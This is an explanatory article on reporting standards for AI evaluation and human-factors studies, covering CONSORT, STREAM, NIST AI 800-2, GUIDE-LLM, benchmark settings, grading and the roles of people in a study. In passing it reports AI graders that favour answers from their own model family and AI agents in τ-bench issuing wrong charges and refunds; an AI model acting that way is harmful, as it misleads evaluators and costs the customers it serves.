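# Reporting standards for empirical AI safety and human-factors studies

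## What is a reporting standard, and what should it let a reader do?

A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a study report must state about its methods and results, usually in the form of a checklist. Medical researchers have written such lists for clinical trials since the 1990s. Researchers who test AI models, or who study people working with AI, began writing theirs much more recently. In both fields, the aim is to let someone who had no part in a study reconstruct from the report which AI system or drug the researchers used, who took part and in what role, under which conditions, and how the team got from raw observations to results.

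An invented study's abstract might say: "Twenty-four software engineers checked code changes written by an AI agent, once with the agent's explanations and once without, and found more faults when they had the explanations (mean scores 62 and 56 out of 100, standard deviation 12 in both conditions)." A condition is one of the set-ups a study compares, here working with and without explanations.

A reader cannot tell from this sentence which model the agent ran on, and a result for one model may not hold for its successor. The engineers could be graduates in their first job or people who had maintained the same code for ten years. The faults could be real bugs from the agent's own work or bugs that the researchers planted, and a planted typo is much easier to spot than a security hole. The reader also doesn't know whether the engineers were told to find every fault or only to decide whether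 the change was fit to use, or which condition came first. If everyone worked without explanations first and with them second, the six extra points could simply be due to practice.

### Reporting and conduct

Health researchers usually call a reporting standard a "reporting guideline". *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines* (Moher, Schulz and colleagues, 2010) defines it as a checklist, flow diagram or text that guides authors in reporting one type of research, developed using an explicit method. The paper adds that a consensus process should be a crucial part of that method, so a list of advice from one researcher would not qualify.

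Such a list concerns reporting, which is separate from conduct, meaning how well the researchers designed and ran the study. If the invented team drew lots so that half the engineers began with explanations, but forgot to mention it, the study would be well conducted but poorly reported. The team could also give everyone the explanations second and say so openly, which would make the report complete but leave the study weak.

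A detail missing from a paper is poor evidence that the researchers skipped the step. In a review of 56 randomised cancer trials run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, all 56 had adequately concealed the upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients, but only 42% of the published papers mentioned it. The group had calculated the sample size in 76% of the trials, but only 16% of the papers reported the calculation. A high score on a reporting checklist is not much better as evidence of good conduct. *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002) scored 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials on a 25-item scale. Trials that analysed patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned had a median score of 15.0. The median was 14.5 for trials that grouped patients by the treatment they actually received, which undoes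 some of the benefit of randomisation.

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, that it is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set the same limit in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities. Other lists deliberately cover how a study is conducted as well as how it is reported. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure what AI access does to people, and many concern conduct. For example, researchers should keep the model version fixed and demand a p-value below 0.005 for a novel causal claim. Anyone who sees a study's checklist score therefore needs to know whether the list covers only reporting or conduct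 too.

### Four uses of a report

How much detail a report needs depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The EQUATOR Network is the main body that collects reporting guidelines in health research. Its *What is a reporting guideline?* lists four example uses: a reader can understand the manuscript, a researcher can replicate the study, a doctor can base a decision on it, and a reviewer can include it in a systematic review. The list doesn't include reanalysing the original data, and CONSORT gained an item on where to find the data and code only in 2025. For studies of AI, reanalysis should be a separate use, which gives this list of four: judging the claim, reanalysing the data, repeating the study, and combining it with others.

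To judge the claim, a reader needs a clear account of the design, but not yet the raw data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template sentence that can be used to test the account. It has slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period and the limits of generalisation. The invented abstract states the outcome and comparison, partly describes the population ("software engineers"), and omits the confidence interval, the period and the limits. The template also contains the word "caused", which a reader can accept only after learning how the team decided the order of conditions.

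To reanalyze the invented study, a reader needs a file of 48 scores, two per engineer, a note on what each column means, the scores of anyone the team excluded, and preferably the analysis code. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers from 62 journals and found that data were available for 24% of them. The project recomputed the results of 143 papers for which it had a dataset. About 54% came out precisely as published, and 74% at least approximately. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, also breaks down the results by the materials analysts had. At least approximate matches were found for 88% of papers with shared data and code, 73% with shared data alone, and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Authors who share code may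 be more careful in general, so these gaps do not measure the effect of sharing code. They do fit the obvious explanation that a written description of an analysis is often too vague to reproduce it from.

Some reanalysts want to try a different analysis on the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalyzed each of 100 claims, each from a different study. About 74% of the reanalyses led to the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate, according to the summary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Code that reruns the original analysis is little help to someone trying a different one. Reanalysts need the individual scores and enough documentation to make their own analytical choices.

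Repeating the study takes materials and procedure, at a level of detail that someone judging the claim would find tedious: the code changes themselves, the full text of the explanations, the instructions, the time limit, the scoring key. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They could not write a complete protocol for a single one from the paper alone. The papers lacked catalogue numbers for reagents, cell densities, and in one example the number of cells injected into each mouse. Writing to the original authors helped with some experiments, but for 32% of them the authors were no help at all or did not reply. The project completed 50. (Missing details were only part of the trouble, since many protocols also needed changes once laboratory work began.)

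This kind of detail matters most when a repeat fails. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 published claims on new data and found a statistically significant result in the original pattern for 55%. Unless the original report describes the set-up, readers can only guess whether each of the other claims failed because the original finding was a fluke or because the new study differed in some way that mattered.

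Evidence synthesis, which combines the results of several studies, requires less detail about procedure but a few exact numbers. In the invented example, a reviewer can divide the difference of 6 points by the standard deviation of 12 to get an effect size of 0.5, which can be compared with results from studies that scored faults on another scale. To decide how much weight to give the study, the reviewer also needs to know how closely the engineers' two scores were correlated, which the abstract doesn't report. Details such as the engineers' experience are also needed, because they may explain why one study found a benefit and another did not. Even the basic numbers are often missing. Errington and colleagues found only representative images or graphs in the original paper for 53 of their 193 experiments.

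A report can therefore work well for one purpose but be nearly useless for another. If the invented team posted its score file and code but kept the code changes private, readers could check the arithmetic but not rerun the experiment.

### The studies in question

Five types of study come up repeatedly in AI safety and human-factors research, and they differ mainly in what people do in them.

A benchmark evaluation scores an AI model on a fixed set of tasks or questions. Often the only people involved are those who attempt the same questions to provide a human baseline. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) mention that a single score can hide the budget spent on developing the system, scoring choices, and failures on individual examples.

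In a human evaluation of AI output, people rate or compare what a model has produced, so the raters' expertise and the rating scale affect the results.

In a red-team exercise, testers try to make a system misbehave or get past its safeguards. If they fail, the result means little until the reader knows how skilled they were and how long they tried.

The invented study is a human-factors experiment, which measures how people perform, make decisions or make mistakes when they use or supervise a technical system.

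A human uplift study measures how access to AI changes what people can do, usually by giving access to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Two studies of "uplift" may address quite different questions, because organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses it for the help AI might give to people who intend harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means changes in performance from one model version to the next.

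### Four ways for a claim to fail

Experimental researchers often classify a study's weaknesses by four kinds of validity, a scheme that Shadish, Cook and Campbell set out in 2002.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. If the score in the invented study counts faults found and ignores false alarms, an engineer who flags every line gets 100, so the score is a poor measure of skill at checking code.

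Internal validity is about whether the conditions caused the difference in results. Some of the invented engineers who didn't get the agent's explanations might have pasted the code into a chatbot and got an explanation anyway. The study would then be comparing two kinds of explanation, and the six-point difference would probably understate the benefit of having one.

External validity is about which other people, tasks, settings and systems the result holds for. If all 24 engineers work for the company that built the agent, they may understand its explanations far more easily than a customer would.

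Statistical conclusion validity is about whether the numbers support the claim. An average gain of six points could mean that all 24 engineers gained six points, or that four gained 36 points each and the other 20 gained nothing. Both patterns are compatible with the means and standard deviations in the abstract, but the first is strong evidence that explanations help engineers in general, and the second is much weaker evidence.

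Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. Even flawless randomisation is no use if the score measures the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds transparency as a fifth principle because outsiders cannot assess the other four without it.

### Where checklists come from and how people make them

Medicine adopted reporting checklists because doctors could not use many of the reports in its journals. Moher and colleagues cite an assessment of 80 trials and reviews chosen for a journal for practising physicians, in which 41 of the original articles described the treatment inadequately. Two 1994 initiatives to improve trial reporting led to CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996. It was revised in 2001, 2010 and April 2025. The current version has 30 items and a diagram that shows how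 many participants entered, left and remained at each stage. Journals that endorse CONSORT tend to publish more complete trial reports, though this does not prove that endorsement is the cause. Other groups wrote checklists for other kinds of research, and the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) keeps a database of them.

Moher and colleagues recommend 18 steps for making such a list. The developers first search the literature for existing standards, evidence of what authors leave out, and known sources of bias. They then draft candidate items, often far too many. *PRISMA-S*, a standard for reporting literature searches, began with 405 items, which its developers merged into 123. Next, in a Delphi exercise, a panel of experts votes anonymously on each item by questionnaire, sees the feedback and votes again, typically for three rounds. A meeting of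 no more than about 30 people discusses the remaining items, and a small group writes the final text.

The makers of a reporting standard must decide when their experts agree on an item. For *PRISMA-S*, at least 70% of the panel had to rate an item 3 or 4 on a four-point scale of importance. The makers of the epidemic forecasting standard described in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* asked for scores from 1 to 10. They kept items with a mean of 8 or more, dropped those below 5 and discussed the rest. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* covers 287 Delphi studies, in which the usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80% agreement. These cut-offs are conventions, and the choice of one can decide whether a borderline item is included. For CONSORT 2025, Hopewell and colleagues had 317 people vote in the first Delphi round and 290 in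 the third. Thirty experts then met, took advisory polls where they differed, and settled the items without a formal threshold.

A checklist's authority rests largely on agreement among experts. Moher and colleagues concede that few items have direct empirical support. The item on concealing upcoming treatment assignments does, but most are included because experts agree that readers need the information. Many developers also skip steps. Of the 60 health guidelines examined in *Methodology and reporting quality of reporting guidelines*, 37% were developed after a search for existing guidelines and 58% after a literature review. For more than 30%, the developers reported no consensus process.

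Standards for AI studies are at an even earlier stage. In the review by Dhar and colleagues, reporting was the least discussed of four groups of concerns about evaluation. It was the subject of 17 out of 192 papers from the main archive of language-processing research. STREAM's developers consulted 23 experts. The 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI access have not yet been through systematic community review or a pilot, and are offered as a starting point for a standard.

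## What must a report say about the AI system and the test it was given?

A model's benchmark score can vary greatly with the test set-up. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model that scores 47.3% in the standard set-up and 52.6% when the testers add software that helps it work through each task. If they also raise the limits on time and text and keep the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A report could truthfully give any of the three as the model's score.

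Three recent documents list the details that readers need. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities in developers' model reports. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests on any subject, which it outlines in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural research that uses language models. Much of the advice overlaps because the same details can change almost any result.

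### The model and its settings

ChatGPT has run on many different models, so a report that names only ChatGPT does not identify the model tested. As Feuerriegel and colleagues point out, even GPT-4o comes in several dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Llama models with the same version number come in sizes as different as 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with large differences in performance. The report also needs the dates on which the team used the model, because commercial developers can change a model without announcing it.

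A report must also say whether the researchers used the model through a chat website or the developer's programming interface (API). A chat website may add instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier conversations, which can differ from those on the API. Suppose the explanations in the invented study of 24 engineers came from a chat with memory switched on. The twentieth explanation could then draw on the previous nineteen, and nobody could reproduce it by sending the same request alone.

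Developers often test a version that they later change before release. Under STREAM, a model report must state whether the tested version is identical to the released one. If the developer tested only other versions, the report must also estimate how much their capabilities differ from the released model's to get full credit. Earlier versions are often weaker, so a reassuringly low score may not apply to the released model.

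Safeguards can lower a model's score without lowering its ability. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 45% when refusals count as wrong answers. But it got 75% of the answered questions right, and someone who bypassed the safeguards might get close to that on the whole test, provided the refused questions are no harder than the rest. Under STREAM, the developer must therefore list the active safeguards and state whether the testers tried to bypass them. Full credit requires a description of how hard they tried, for example in hours of work, and the report should also disclose how much refusals affected the result. Testing a version without safeguards may also understate the model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two tests, possibly because the training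 that removes refusals also does some damage to the model.

Most models receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message, and then a prompt for the task. Small changes to either can alter the answers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers found that AI agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as an unresponsive service, but could fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

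Testers often rewrite a prompt several times after seeing the first results, but readers can't tell this from a report that gives only the final wording. In its *Best Practice* on automated evaluation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. It also says that either policy is reasonable, depending on the aim: testers should look for a prompt that suits each model if they want to know what it can do at its best, and keep the wording fixed if they want to know how models respond to one particular prompt. The two policies can produce different rankings, so a table of scores needs a note on which one the testers followed.

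Tools and surrounding software can improve test results as much as a better model can. The software around an agent, often called scaffolding, may break a task into steps, run code, or send error messages back to the model for another try. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others in which such additions could each raise benchmark results enough to rival those of significantly larger models. Web search should be reported separately, because a model with internet access may find the answers to a published test online. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the NIST draft treats internet access as an especially consequential choice for this reason.

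A report should also give the settings that control how the model produces text. Language models write in small units called tokens and choose each one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is, although some variation remains even at zero because of how the hardware works. Some newer models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature, and a report on such a model should mention that instead of leaving the entry blank. The maximum number of tokens can matter more. If the limit cuts off a long answer before its conclusion, the grader will probably mark it wrong, and models that reason at length will lose the most points. Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which can raise both scores and costs.

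The number of attempts can have the largest effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 30%. If the testers allow five independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, its expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A second model that solves the same 30% of the tasks on every attempt, and never solves the rest, scores 30% under both rules. The two models look identical in a report that gives only the average score for one attempt.

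Readers also need to know who or what picks the best attempt. If the testers use the answer key to choose among five answers, the score depends on help that an ordinary user would not have. The score is closer to what a user would experience if the model has to choose its own final answer. Both scores can be worth reporting, especially for dangerous capabilities, where one success in many attempts may be enough to cause harm.

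### The questions and the scoring

A benchmark's name does not identify which questions the system was given. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The paper's catalogue traces this number to an accuracy figure that the firm Artificial Analysis published for one part of MATH-500, a particular version of the benchmark. A score for the full set could be quite different.

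A report should state how many questions the model attempted, how many the full test contains, and how the testers chose among them. If they ran 50 questions out of 200 and picked the ones that earlier models got wrong, the score will be lower than on a random 50. The number of questions also limits how precise the score can be.

The age of the test questions also matters. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a question asking who is currently Prime Minister of Canada. A model can be marked wrong on this question because the answer key is out of date. Old public questions may also have entered the model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

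A single example question can be more informative than a paragraph of description. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a private test of 33 questions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report gives the subject but no example, so readers cannot tell whether the questions require recalling facts or planning, or whether a brief answer is enough. STREAM requires one question with a sample answer, though developers may redact sensitive parts. For full credit, they must also state whether the example is typical, because an unusually easy one would make a high score look unimpressive.

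A test's answer format can determine whether a new model appears to have improved. Reed and colleagues show this with the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a format with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the earlier model o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model must identify all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

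The stricter format makes lucky guesses much less likely. If exactly one of five options is correct, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. If any non-empty combination of the five could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The format can also magnify small differences between models. As a rough illustration, suppose a model must judge five statements per question and its errors are independent. If it judges 85% of statements correctly, it gets all five right on 0.85⁵, or 44%, of the questions. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right on 35% of the questions, so it scores nine points lower even though its accuracy per statement is only four points lower.

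However, the four published scores do not isolate the effect of the format, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, but 59% is low for a ceiling, and chance may also have affected the scores. OpenAI named the format it used but did not warn readers of its o3 report that the choice of format might hide an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after that report came out. In the same report, OpenAI did clearly explain a change of format for another test, ProtocolQA, which it had converted from multiple choice to open answers.

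Scoring rules raise similar problems in open-ended tests. If a model describes nine of ten steps in a procedure correctly, it gets 90% under a rule that awards a point per step and zero under a rule that requires the whole procedure to be right. "Accuracy" can also be ambiguous, because some testers accept only an exact match with the answer key and others allow small deviations. A tester who requires an exact match will reject a correct answer given in a different unit of measurement from the key.

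Answer keys also contain plain mistakes, which is why STREAM has a criterion on who wrote the key and how they checked it. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. The errors made some agents look overconfident by marking them wrong on tasks they had confidently and correctly solved. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

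### When an AI model does the grading

Many open-ended tests use a second AI model as the grader. Grading is hard because two answers can mean the same thing in completely different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models like the one under test. The grader may also be biased. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from models in their own family and tend to give them higher marks. A developer that grades its new release with its own model could therefore get an inflated score without intending to.

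STREAM has three criteria for AI graders. The report must name the grading model and describe any changes to it. It must also describe the grader's instructions, and for full credit it must include an example grading prompt and state whether each score combines several grades. It must state whether anyone compared the grades with those of human experts or another AI grader, and how closely they agreed. ISED also calls for the version of the grading model, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking the grades against human judgement on a representative sample.

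Some statistics on agreement are much more useful than others. If experts would pass only 10 out of 100 answers, a grader that fails every answer agrees with them 90% of the time but is useless. Cohen's kappa, which STREAM accepts, corrects for chance agreement and would be zero here. STREAM also accepts Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the answers. In one of its sample texts, experts regrade 192 of 1,920 answers and the correlation is about 0.8. But a grader that gave every answer one point too many would have a perfect correlation of 1 with the experts, even though every score would be too high.

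For pass-or-fail grading, two error rates would be more informative. Call the share of correct answers that the grader rejects *m*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts *f*, and the true score *t*. The reported score is then

*s* = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*.

With *m* at 5% and *f* at 10%, a model with a true score of 20% gets a reported score of 27%, and one with a true score of 90% gets 86.5%. This shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 59.5. A reader who knows both rates can calculate the true score *t* from the reported score *s* with *t* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*). For the weaker model, this is (27 − 10) / 85, which is 20%.

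The correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same in each condition. Suppose an AI grader in the invented study compares the engineers' notes with a list of known faults. Engineers who have read the agent's explanations may borrow its vocabulary, and the grader may accept a vague note more readily when it uses the agent's wording. A bias of six points would account for the whole difference between the conditions. To rule this out, the team would have to compare the AI's grades with human grades separately in each condition and report both results.

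### STREAM and three model reports

STREAM contains 28 criteria in six categories: the threat the test is meant to help assess (three criteria), the test's construction and grading (nine), elicitation (three), the model's results (three), comparison with people or another reference point (five), and interpretation (five). Some criteria are alternatives. For instance, a test usually has either human or AI graders, and it either has a human baseline or lacks one. In that case, at most 23 criteria apply to a single test.

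Each criterion has a minimum requirement, and most have a further requirement for full credit. A report that meets only the minimum gets half a point, and one that meets both gets a full point. For example, under the criterion on AI graders, a report gets half a point for naming the grading model and the other half for describing how the developer modified it. A report that states the number of questions gets full credit if the testers ran the whole test. If they ran only part of it, the report must also give the size of the original test and explain their selection.

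McCaslin and colleagues give a developer credit only for details in the model report itself, not for those in the benchmark's original paper, even if the report links to it. They want readers to have all the evidence in one place, which is reasonable for a document that supports a safety claim. Under this rule, a low score does not prove that the missing details are secret, since they may be published elsewhere. A developer can still get credit for details that are too sensitive to publish if an independent body that has seen them provides a statement.

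Reed and colleagues applied these rules to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports dated from April to June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Two of the researchers independently rated most of the tests, then all three raters discussed the ratings and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. The companies could object before the ratings became final. All three raters had helped to write STREAM, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

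For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best rating that any test in any report achieved. By this measure, the reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven at all. No report contained an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would give up its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

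The figure of 16 combines the best parts of three documents, and no single test came close to it. In the o3 report, ProtocolQA met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and a test with long written answers met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The developers also left out different things, even for the same test. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two developers gave a human baseline but no labelled confidence intervals.

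Many of these gaps would be easy to close. For example, a developer can copy the number of questions in a public benchmark from its original paper. Full details of elicitation take more work to report and may reveal commercial methods. A simple count of criteria doesn't reflect this difference, and it gives a missing model version the same weight as a missing forecast of how future models will perform.

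Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with model reports from 2026. All three models now have successors, so the counts describe practice in spring 2025 at companies that were more open than most.

### An audit of public test results

Reuel and colleagues looked at a much larger body of results in June 2026, though in far less depth. Their catalogue, called Evaluation Cards, combines three types of source: a community repository of test results, automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and public lists of models. The results come from leaderboards, from the logs of common testing software and from direct contributions. They cover 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. (The abstract has 101,843 results and ten interviews with users of such data, while the body of the paper has 101,955 and twelve.)

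The researchers matched up the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, then grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure. They checked whether each combination included the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of AI agents, they also checked for the testing software, the evaluation plan and limits such as the budget. At least one of these fields was missing from 48,698 combinations (96.5%). The token limit was missing from 95.6% of all combinations and the temperature from 93.9%, and no test of an agent had a recorded plan or limits.

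This is a low bar because the list of fields leaves out the random seed and the hardware, so even the remaining 3.5% may be impossible to reproduce exactly. But a field that is empty in the catalogue may be filled in elsewhere. A leaderboard often shows only the score, while the settings are in a paper's appendix that the software did not read. For models that do not let users choose a temperature, there may be no temperature to report. The 96.5% is a good measure of what someone finds in public collections of results, but it probably overstates how often the testers failed to write the settings down anywhere.

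The same caution applies to the gap between developers and outsiders. The catalogue had results from both the developer and an independent tester for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in 0.0%. Developers may well be less forthcoming about their own models. But outsiders may be more likely to use open testing software that records the settings automatically, while developers tend to publish scores in blog posts and model reports. An audit that read the developers' documents by hand, as Reed and colleagues did, would almost certainly find some of the missing information.

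Reuel and colleagues also measured how well each benchmark was documented, using a list of 28 fields that includes its purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields filled in (10.7%). Every benchmark had a score and a score type, and none had a link to a preregistered plan. However, many of the fields depend on descriptions in the catalogue, which had matching ones for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark probably lacks a description, so the figure partly measures how much documentation the catalogue had collected.

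Missing settings become a practical problem when two organisations report different scores for the same model and benchmark. The catalogue had 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues had set. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since the threshold does not account for random variation. Others may come from a different prompt, token limit or number of attempts, but readers cannot identify the cause without the settings.

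### NIST AI 800-2 and GUIDE-LLM

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff who test language models and agents at companies, government bodies and independent organisations. Its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, whereas STREAM covers only reporting. Compliance is voluntary. Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was still citing the draft in July.

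The draft goes further than STREAM on sharing raw material. According to Princeton University researchers, it recommends that testers consider publishing results for individual questions alongside averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. If testers ran each task more than once, results per question would distinguish the two models in the earlier example, one of which solved each task 30% of the time while the other solved 30% of the tasks every time.

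Transcripts can reveal failures that no score records. When the Princeton team went through transcripts from τ-bench, it found that the agents' most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. The team therefore wants NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for judging agents' safety.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also produced a template for evaluation reports. ISED recommends it as an example, but warns that templates must stay flexible because rigid ones could encourage testers to game them. A separate NIST draft, AI 300-1, covers general documentation of models and datasets.

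*GUIDE-LLM* is for behavioural and social scientists who use a language model to label texts, stand in for human participants or talk to real ones, or who study the models themselves. Feuerriegel and colleagues developed it in two rounds of voting, with 68 experts in the first and 80 in the second, and kept the items that more than two-thirds of the second panel wanted to include. Two of the 14 items cover the model's purpose and how much people supervised it, five cover the model and its settings, and two cover the prompts. The other five cover personal data, human checks of the output, processing of the output, shared code, and competing interests.

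Several of these items have no separate counterpart in STREAM, including those on memory between conversations and on financial ties to AI companies. GUIDE-LLM has no item on the number of test questions, an example question or the scoring rule, because many of the studies it covers contain no benchmark. More surprisingly, GUIDE-LLM's item on leaked test material did not get enough votes and is only optional, although Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen a study's materials during training and that this threatens the validity of the results. Leaving the item optional is defensible when a model writes explanations for engineers, but a researcher who gives a model a published psychology test should treat it as compulsory.

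GUIDE-LLM would suit the invented study better than STREAM, because the AI system is part of what the engineers work with and is not being scored on a test. A short entry is enough. After the exact name and dated version of the model, it could read: "We called the model through the developer's API from 2 to 6 March 2026, with the default temperature, a limit of 800 tokens, no web search and no memory between calls. We generated one explanation for each code change, edited none of them, and showed every engineer the same text. The appendix contains all prompts." If another model wrote the code changes, it needs its own entry, because a different model would have introduced different faults for the engineers to find.

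## What must a report say about the people involved, and who did what?

The abstract of the invented study mentions only 24 engineers, but somebody also had to choose or plant the faults, write the prompt for the agent's explanations, instruct the engineers, score their answers and analyse the scores. Any of these people could have produced the six-point difference without meaning to. If the prompt writer knew where the faults were and kept rewording the prompt until the explanations pointed at them, the study would show only that hints help.

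The table lists nine possible roles in a study. Few studies have all nine, and one person often fills several. The least familiar is probably the hidden operator in a "Wizard of Oz" study, who writes or selects some of the responses while participants believe they are using a computer system. Designers use this method to try out a system before anyone has built it.

| Role | What the report should state | Misreading this prevents |
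|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, recruitment, relevant experience, training, pay, instructions, what they knew of the study's purpose | Taking a result for students, or for the developer's own staff, as a result for professionals in general |
| Graders | Number, recruitment, qualifications, training, pay, scoring instructions, whether they knew the condition | Taking the graders' expectations for a real difference in quality |
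| People who set the human baseline | Number, recruitment, field and level of expertise, pay and bonuses, time limit, permitted tools | Taking a win over unsuitable or unmotivated people for expert ability |
| Red-teamers | Number, recruitment, skills, pay, hours worked, access to the system, what they knew of its safeguards | Taking a brief or unskilled attempt for proof that a system is secure |
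| Experimenters | Who ran the sessions, their training and script, what help they could give, whether they knew the condition | Taking the effect of encouragement for the effect of the AI |
| Hidden operators | Number, expertise, training, rules for responding, what they could see, whether participants guessed | Taking a person's ability for a machine's |
| Prompt writers | Number, expertise, hours worked, whether they had seen the questions, the answers or early results | Taking the product of expert tuning for what an ordinary user would get |
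| Analysts | Who chose and ran the analysis, their expertise, whether they knew which condition was which, who checked the code | Taking a choice that someone made after seeing the results for a planned one |
| Funders | Money, free access or computing credit, any say over design or publication | Taking a test that a developer paid for as an independent one |

Of these details, researchers most easily forget to report what participants knew, because they knew it themselves all along. If the invented team told its engineers that it hoped to prove the value of explanations, some engineers may have tried harder when they had explanations, which psychologists call a demand effect.

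### The ReproHum project

Some of the best evidence on how often papers omit such details comes from ReproHum, a project in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language. NLP researchers often ask people to rate the text a system produces. ReproHum's organisers wanted several laboratories to repeat a set of these evaluations to learn which features make a result easy to reproduce. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail why they had to change the plan.

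In July 2022, the team searched a leading NLP conference and a leading journal for papers published since 2018 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. The team removed long-term studies, studies that needed highly specialised participants such as doctors, studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in evaluator payments, and papers that only discussed human evaluation. That left 116 papers.

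At most five of the 116 papers contained enough public information for someone else to repeat the evaluation. The type of participant was unclear in 37 papers, the number of participants in 59, and the number of judgements in 15.

The team then emailed an author of each paper. Authors replied for 45 papers (39%), while the other 71 emails went unanswered even after reminders. Sixteen of the authors who replied could not send the texts that the evaluators had judged or the interface they had used. Eight exchanges stalled, and the team excluded one more paper because its experiment was too different from the rest. This left 20 papers, containing 28 experiments, with enough detail to continue. Authors who replied but could not help had usually left a position, typically as a graduate student, and the files were gone.

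Even then, the team lacked some of the details it needed for eight of the 28 experiments. The missing details sometimes included the number of participants, whether they had to be native speakers, and which texts they judged. The 20 complete experiments came from 15 papers, or 13% of the original 116.

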